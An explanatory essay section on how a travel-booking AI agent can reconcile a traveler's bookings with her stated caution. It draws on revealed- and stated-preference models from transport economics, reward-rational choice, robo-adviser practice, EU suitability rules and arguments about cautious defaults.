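When the traveler's bookings disagree with her description of herself, the agent can use both. Transport economists faced a version of this problem decades ago. Records of the trains and buses people take show real decisions, but faster services usually cost more, which makes it hard to tell how much people will pay for speed. The records also contain nothing about trains that don't exist yet. A survey can vary price and speed separately and describe a new train, but people may not do what they say they would.

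### One model for choices and answers

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed fitting a single model to both kinds of data in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). In a later application, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, used two equations:

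utility in real choices = β·x + α·w + error

utility in survey answers = β·x + γ·z + error

The variable x stands for features that matter in both settings, such as time and cost. Using the same β in both equations means assuming that people trade time against money the same way in the survey as at the station. The term α·w covers anything that affects only real choices. The term γ·z covers biases in the answers, along with the appeal of trains that don't exist yet. The errors can also differ in size, so a scale parameter, much like λ in the logit rule, allows the answers to be more or less noisy than the choices.

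The study was for a railway that wanted to know how many bus and car passengers would switch to rail if it ran more trains with high-grade carriages. Real choices alone implied that business travelers valued an hour of travel time at about $10. The survey alone implied $3, and the joint model implied $4. All three figures are very imprecise because none of the estimated effects of travel time differed significantly from zero.

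The joint figure also depends on β being the same in both settings, and the published results cast some doubt on that. Two separate models fit the data better than the joint model by more than chance would usually explain (p < 0.01 on a likelihood-ratio test). But this test treats every answer as independent, and the 434 survey answers came from only about 114 people. Morikawa and colleagues warn that the usual margins of error are wrong if one person's errors are related to each other. *Combining RP and SP data* makes a similar criticism of a popular shortcut for fitting such models.

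To forecast ridership, the researchers used the equation for real choices and took only the appeal of the high-grade trains from the survey. They predicted that running 13 of these trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%. A railway needs to know who will buy a ticket, so it makes sense for it to treat behavior as the standard and any difference in the survey answers as bias. But an agent trying to serve the traveler's reflective preference can't assume that her behavior is unbiased.

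Her self-rating needs slightly different treatment because it isn't a choice between flights. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, use people's ratings as indicators of a hidden factor that also affects their choices. An agent could treat "I'm cautious" the same way, as a noisy sign of a trait that also influences her bookings.

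### Treating everything as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply a similar idea to almost anything a person does around a robot. For each piece of evidence, the designer specifies what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for the robot's behavior. The logit rule then gives the probability of what she did under any possible set of goals. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that she preferred it to stop.

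The same approach works for language. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. If the traveler writes "no layovers under 90 minutes", a nine-hour layover satisfies the rule, but the agent can infer that she doesn't want one.

To combine several pieces of evidence, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

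P(all the evidence) = P(first piece) × P(second piece) × …

Each piece of evidence can have its own λ, so a hurried click can count for less than a careful answer. Suppose the agent thinks the traveler is equally likely to be cautious or bold. A cautious traveler would book a particular tight connection 20% of the time and call herself cautious 70% of the time. A bold one would book it 60% of the time and call herself cautious 40% of the time. If she does both, the chance that she is cautious is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%.

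Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once her preferences are known. If she calls herself cautious in her profile, in a chat and in a hotel review, and the agent counts all three, the chance rises to 64%. But if she was only repeating herself, the agent has learned very little from the second and third. Similarly, if the errors in 20 bookings have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, perhaps because she misjudges every connection in the same way, the average of all 20 bookings is only about as informative as three independent ones.

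The formula also has no separate term for bias, unlike the transport model. A designer could build a known bias into the options or their meanings, but λ represents only how noisy a source is. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with the wrong model of the person may learn worse goals than a designer would have written by hand.

### Averaging two estimates

Suppose the traveler's choices suggest a relative risk aversion of r = 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and her self-rating suggests 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. (Converting a self-rating into r is dubious, but suppose the agent has done it.) If both are unbiased measures of the same r and their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

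combined r = (0.9/0.6² + 0.4/0.3²) / (1/0.6² + 1/0.3²) = 0.5

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/0.6² + 1/0.3²) ≈ 0.27

The self-rating gets four times the weight because its standard deviation is half as large. The combined estimate is also more certain than either source alone, which seems odd when the two disagree. The formula for its standard deviation doesn't include the difference between the estimates, so the result would still be 0.27 if they were 0.4 and 4.

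The sources may well be measuring different things. Her choices might reflect how she handles small sums of money, and her self-rating might reflect a memory of running through an airport. To allow for this, the agent can add a bias to each source:

estimate from choices = r + bias of choices + noise

estimate from self-rating = r + bias of self-rating + noise

Suppose each bias is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of each source then rises by 0.25, which changes both the weights and the result:

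| Assumption | Combined r | Standard deviation | Standard deviation with 100 times as much data from each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Noise and bias | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The last column shows why the bias term matters. More bookings and ratings reduce the noise but not the bias, so an agent that assumes the errors are only noise will eventually become almost certain of an answer that may be wrong.

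Even the first result is less precise than it looks. For values within one standard deviation of 0.5, a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth anywhere from $5 to $41. With the bias terms included, the range widens to between $0 and $46.

This one traveler's data aren't enough to estimate the size of the biases. Her two estimates differ by 0.5, and noise alone would produce a typical difference of about 0.67, so the gap isn't even evidence that a bias exists. Data from many travelers would show whether self-ratings usually suggest less caution than choices do, but not which source is wrong, because different combinations of the two biases can produce the same gap. Marketing researchers avoid this difficulty by treating purchases as the target. *Reality Check* describes marked inconsistencies between survey estimates and market behavior, and combines the two partly to improve forecasts. To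 learn a reflective preference, the agent needs evidence of what people endorse after thinking about it, such as which bookings they regret even when nothing went wrong.

### Borrowing evidence from other decisions

The agent may have dozens of bookings for one kind of decision and none for another. It could estimate each kind separately, which leaves it with nothing to go on for a new one, or assume that the traveler is equally cautious about everything, which the insurance data contradict. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between these. It assumes that her caution in each domain is a general level plus a deviation for that domain, and it estimates each domain as

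w × (her average in that domain) + (1 − w) × (her general level)

The weight w rises with the number of decisions she has made in that domain and with how much people's preferences usually vary across domains. It falls as single decisions get noisier. If the noise variance of one decision is three times the variance across domains, then w = n / (n + 3) after n decisions.

Suppose her general level is 0.3 standard deviations more cautious than the average traveler's. In this table, positive numbers mean more cautious than average:

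| Kind of decision | Number of decisions | Average in those decisions | Weight on that average | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket insurance | 27 | +1.6 | 0.90 | +1.47 |
| Connections | 12 | −0.4 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Hotels in storm season | 1 | −1.3 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Medical cover abroad | 0 | none | 0 | +0.30 |

For insurance and connections, the agent relies mostly on her record. Her single reckless hotel booking is weak evidence, so the agent moves its estimate for hotels most of the way back toward her general level of risk tolerance. For medical cover, it uses the general level alone.

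Pooling helps only if people's general levels account for much of the difference between them in each domain. In the model, that share equals the correlation between two domains. It would be only about 6% for health insurance and retirement investments at Alcoa, so a designer should pool only related decisions, such as ticket and baggage insurance. The numbers in the table also depend on assumed variances. An agent would have to estimate these from many users, because one person provides too few domains to estimate how much domains usually differ.

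### When more behavior makes the estimate worse

Precision weighting tends to favor behavior, because systems can collect so much of it. A website may have thousands of clicks for every survey answer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), shows how this can go wrong even when a company wants to make its users happy. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping somebody moves the bowl.

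In their model, a person reading posts online has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, there is a probability q that her considered side still wants to continue. Once it has had enough, she keeps reading anyway as long as each new post appeals to her impulsive side, which happens with probability p. Each post is worth v to her until her considered side has had enough, and each one costs W in time she could have spent elsewhere. On average,

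posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

With v = 3 and W = 1, the results are:

| q | p | Posts she wanted to read | Posts she reads | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same average session length, but the benefit is ten times as large in one as in the other. A company that sees only how long people stay can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its posts harder to resist, sessions lengthen until p passes 0.8, which looks to the company like steady improvement. After that, visiting does her more harm than good, so she suddenly quits.

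Kleinberg and colleagues still see a use for behavioral data, because people who consume more of some kinds of content are better off. They suggest using a small number of survey answers to find out whether a platform has that kind of content. The platform can rely on its behavioral data if people are happier after longer sessions, and should rely on it less if they aren't.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the preferences of a person's considered side are the real ones. This assumption is normative, though many people would accept it for potato chips. The model also deals with self-control rather than risk, but insurance offers at checkout could work similarly because they appear when the traveler is tired and wants to finish. Twenty policies bought that way may be weaker evidence of her reflective preference than one she chose after comparing prices at home. The agent could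 ask her about a few purchases of each kind, then give less weight to the kind she wouldn't repeat.

### What robo-advisers do

Robo-advisers, which invest people's money automatically, have dealt with these problems for longer than booking agents have. Most start with a questionnaire. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) reports that Wealthfront asked clients how they would react to a fall in the market, and whether they cared more about gains, more about losses, or equally about both. Wealthfront combined their answers with facts such as years to retirement. The same paper cites a 2003 experiment in which investors completed six standard risk questionnaires, and their scores correlated only weakly with one another.

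People with higher questionnaire scores tend to hold riskier portfolios, but this is weak evidence that the scores capture what they want. If an adviser picks the portfolio based on the score, the two will match whether or not the score is right. The portfolio may also reflect the adviser's own tastes, since most advisers invest their own money much as they tell clients to invest, according to research summarized by Larry Swedroe.

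A study of 2,374 clients of an Italian bank, summarized by CFA Institute (2017), compared clients' ratings of their own risk tolerance, their answers to a 13-item questionnaire, and the risk of their actual portfolios. The researchers divided each measure into quarters and used the questionnaire to decide between the self-rating and the portfolio when the two conflicted. If the questionnaire matched the portfolio, they concluded that the client had misjudged her own risk tolerance. If it matched the self-rating, they concluded that the portfolio was too risky or too safe for her. Conflicts between self-ratings and portfolios were more common among clients who knew less about finance, and cautious clients were more consistent.

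A third measure is useful, but a majority vote among the three is a poor way to decide which is right. The questionnaire and the self-rating both depend on what a client says, so they may agree because they share an error. Dividing noisy scores into quarters also guarantees many mismatches, even if all three measures capture the same preference.

Alsabah and colleagues propose learning from portfolio choices instead. In each period, their robo-adviser either invests using its current estimate of the client's risk aversion or asks her to choose a portfolio, which costs her time. A common version of their model assumes that she maximizes

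average return − θ × variance of the return

so a choice of portfolio reveals θ, her aversion to risk. In a simulation based on past business cycles, the robo-adviser did better for the client than she did by choosing for herself, even when choosing cost her nothing, because it averaged out her mistakes.

That result depends on the assumption that her choices are right on average. The paper says the analysis could be extended to a consistent bias, but the adviser would then have to know its direction and size. The adviser would also have to know what she believes about the market. Suppose stocks return 5 percentage points more than a safe investment, with a variance of 0.04, and she puts half her money in them. If she knows these figures, θ is 1.25. If she wrongly expects a difference of 8 points, the same choice implies a θ of 2. Someone with that θ who knew the true figures would put only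 about 31% in stocks.

Deciding which changes in a client's behavior to respect is harder. Clients of the robo-adviser Betterment tend to take more risk after the market has done well. Alsabah and colleagues model this as a real change in risk preference, but in the same paper they list "trend chasing" among the well-known biases that robo-advice reduces. An adviser who sees a client move into stocks after a good year can't tell from her trades which description is correct.

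Regulators put more emphasis on asking the client. ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, explains in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) how investment firms should check that their advice suits a client. (MiFID II is the law behind these checks.) Firms should look for contradictions, such as a prudent client with ambitious goals, and contact the client to resolve any that matter. For robo-advisers, the guidelines suggest alerting clients to inconsistent answers or flagging the answers for review. Firms should also consider a client's ability to bear losses, which is separate from her willingness to risk them.

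Under ESMA's guidelines, firms should avoid self-assessments of risk tolerance. A firm should ask how large a loss clients would accept over a given period, rather than whether they feel comfortable with risk. The answer is then a measurable amount, although the question is still hypothetical. Unlike the NOAA panel, ESMA generally opposes letting people skip questions, since a firm can't give suitable advice without the information.

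US rules have similar aims. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to consider a customer's risk tolerance along with age, finances and other circumstances. Robo-advisers usually register as investment advisers, who have a fiduciary duty to their clients. Neither the EU rules nor the US rules include a formula for weighing what clients say against how they trade.

European lawmakers have also tried to reduce the number of questions. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) describes a proposed "suitability lite" check, which would have let advisers skip the full assessment of a client's knowledge, experience and existing investments when recommending cheap, simple and well-diversified products. But the European Parliament unexpectedly voted down new rules for small investors on November 12, 2026, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* reported. The idea is still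 sensible, because an adviser needs to know less about a client when the product would suit almost anyone.

### Choosing a flight when the preference is uncertain

A booking agent can often use the same idea. Suppose it knows that the traveler minds losing an hour k times as much as she values saving one, but k could plausibly be anything from 1 to 4. The 45-minute connection has a 90% chance of saving two hours and a 10% chance of losing eight, so it is worth 1.8 − 0.8k hours to her compared with the long layover. Suppose there is also a 75-minute connection, which has a 98% chance of saving an hour and a half and a 2% chance of losing eight.

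| Flight | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long layover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75-minute connection | 1.31 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 45-minute connection | 1.00 | 0.20 | −1.40 |

The 75-minute connection is best for every plausible value of k, so the agent should book it without asking her. This only works if the range of plausible values reflects the real uncertainty about her preferences. An overconfident estimate would make the range too narrow, and the agent could then miss a value of k for which this connection is the wrong choice.

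If the 75-minute connection is sold out, the best booking depends on her preference. Suppose the agent considers k = 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. The 45-minute connection is then slightly worse on average than the long layover, so without more information the agent should book the layover. If it could find out her exact k, it would book the 45-minute connection when k was 1 or 2, for an average gain of (1.00 + 0.20 + 0) / 3 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. An imperfect answer would be worth less, but a ten-second question is probably still worthwhile.

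Jeon and colleagues suggest instead that the robot ask for whatever kind of feedback should teach it most about the person's goals. In their tests, demonstrations taught it most at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. But the most informative question isn't always worth asking. While the 75-minute connection is available, no answer about k would change today's booking, however informative it was. The answer might help with later trips, so an agent that expects to make many bookings for her could reasonably ask a little more than today's decision requires. It should also ask about the actual tradeoff: "Would you accept a one-in-ten chance of arriving eight hours late to save two hours?"

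Showing the user the contradiction is better when the agent can't tell which of two rules she wants it to follow. It might write, "You asked me to be careful, and you've booked nine connections under an hour. Should I keep booking those?" She may explain that she meant careful with money. The wording of the question and pressure to appear consistent could sway her reply, so the agent should offer "both are right" as an answer and avoid implying that she has made a mistake.

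A company that earns a commission on insurance has a reason to raise only the contradictions that lead to a sale. To guard against a similar problem, ESMA suggests that firms check whether a client's risk profile changed just before a recommended purchase, in case someone nudged her into changing it. A booking company could run the same check when a user becomes "more cautious" on the insurance page.

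### Should the default be cautious?

Sometimes the agent can't ask, and no option suits everyone. Lara Buchak, who defends some violations of expected utility as rational, argues that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. She reasons that people can fairly object when someone else takes a gamble for them that they would reasonably have refused, but have less reason to object to being kept safe.

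This is persuasive when a loss would be large and permanent. If the agent must decide whether to put $5,000 of the traveler's savings into a nonrefundable cruise while she is asleep, it should wait. The argument is much weaker for small, repeated decisions. Suppose the agent defaults to caution and buys the $40 policy against a 5% chance of losing $500 on each of 20 trips a year. She pays $800 a year to avoid an average loss of $500. In about three years out of four, she would have saved money by buying none of the policies. An agent that makes all 20 decisions should consider the total, even though each purchase looks prudent alone.

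It is also hard to say where reasonable caution ends. Under Buchak's formula, someone who weights a chance p of doing better as p² would refuse that policy if the price rose to $60, while someone who uses p³ would pay up to about $71. The default then depends on whether p³ is still reasonable, which the theory doesn't settle. "Cautious" can also mean different things for the same trip. A later flight protects her from a missed connection, but it may leave her driving home at two in the morning.

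The choice of default depends partly on what the agent is supposed to be. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a *proxy*, which copies its user's attitude to risk, from an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. They compare this with human representatives, such as a personal assistant, who mostly follows the client's wishes, and a lawyer, who also has to follow professional rules. A booking agent has little choice but to start as a tool, because it has no user to copy yet. As it learns, it can become more of a proxy but keep firm limits on spending and on decisions that can't be undone.

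For ordinary bookings, a default based on typical travelers should become more cautious as the possible loss grows or becomes harder to reverse. For the $40 policy, the traveler's record is long enough to replace that default if she knew the odds when she bought the earlier policies and wouldn't undo those purchases. For the tight connection, her record and her instructions still conflict, so the agent should book the 75-minute flight if there is one and ask her if there isn't. If she doesn't reply before the fare expires, the agent can book the long layover with free cancellation and let her switch in the morning.
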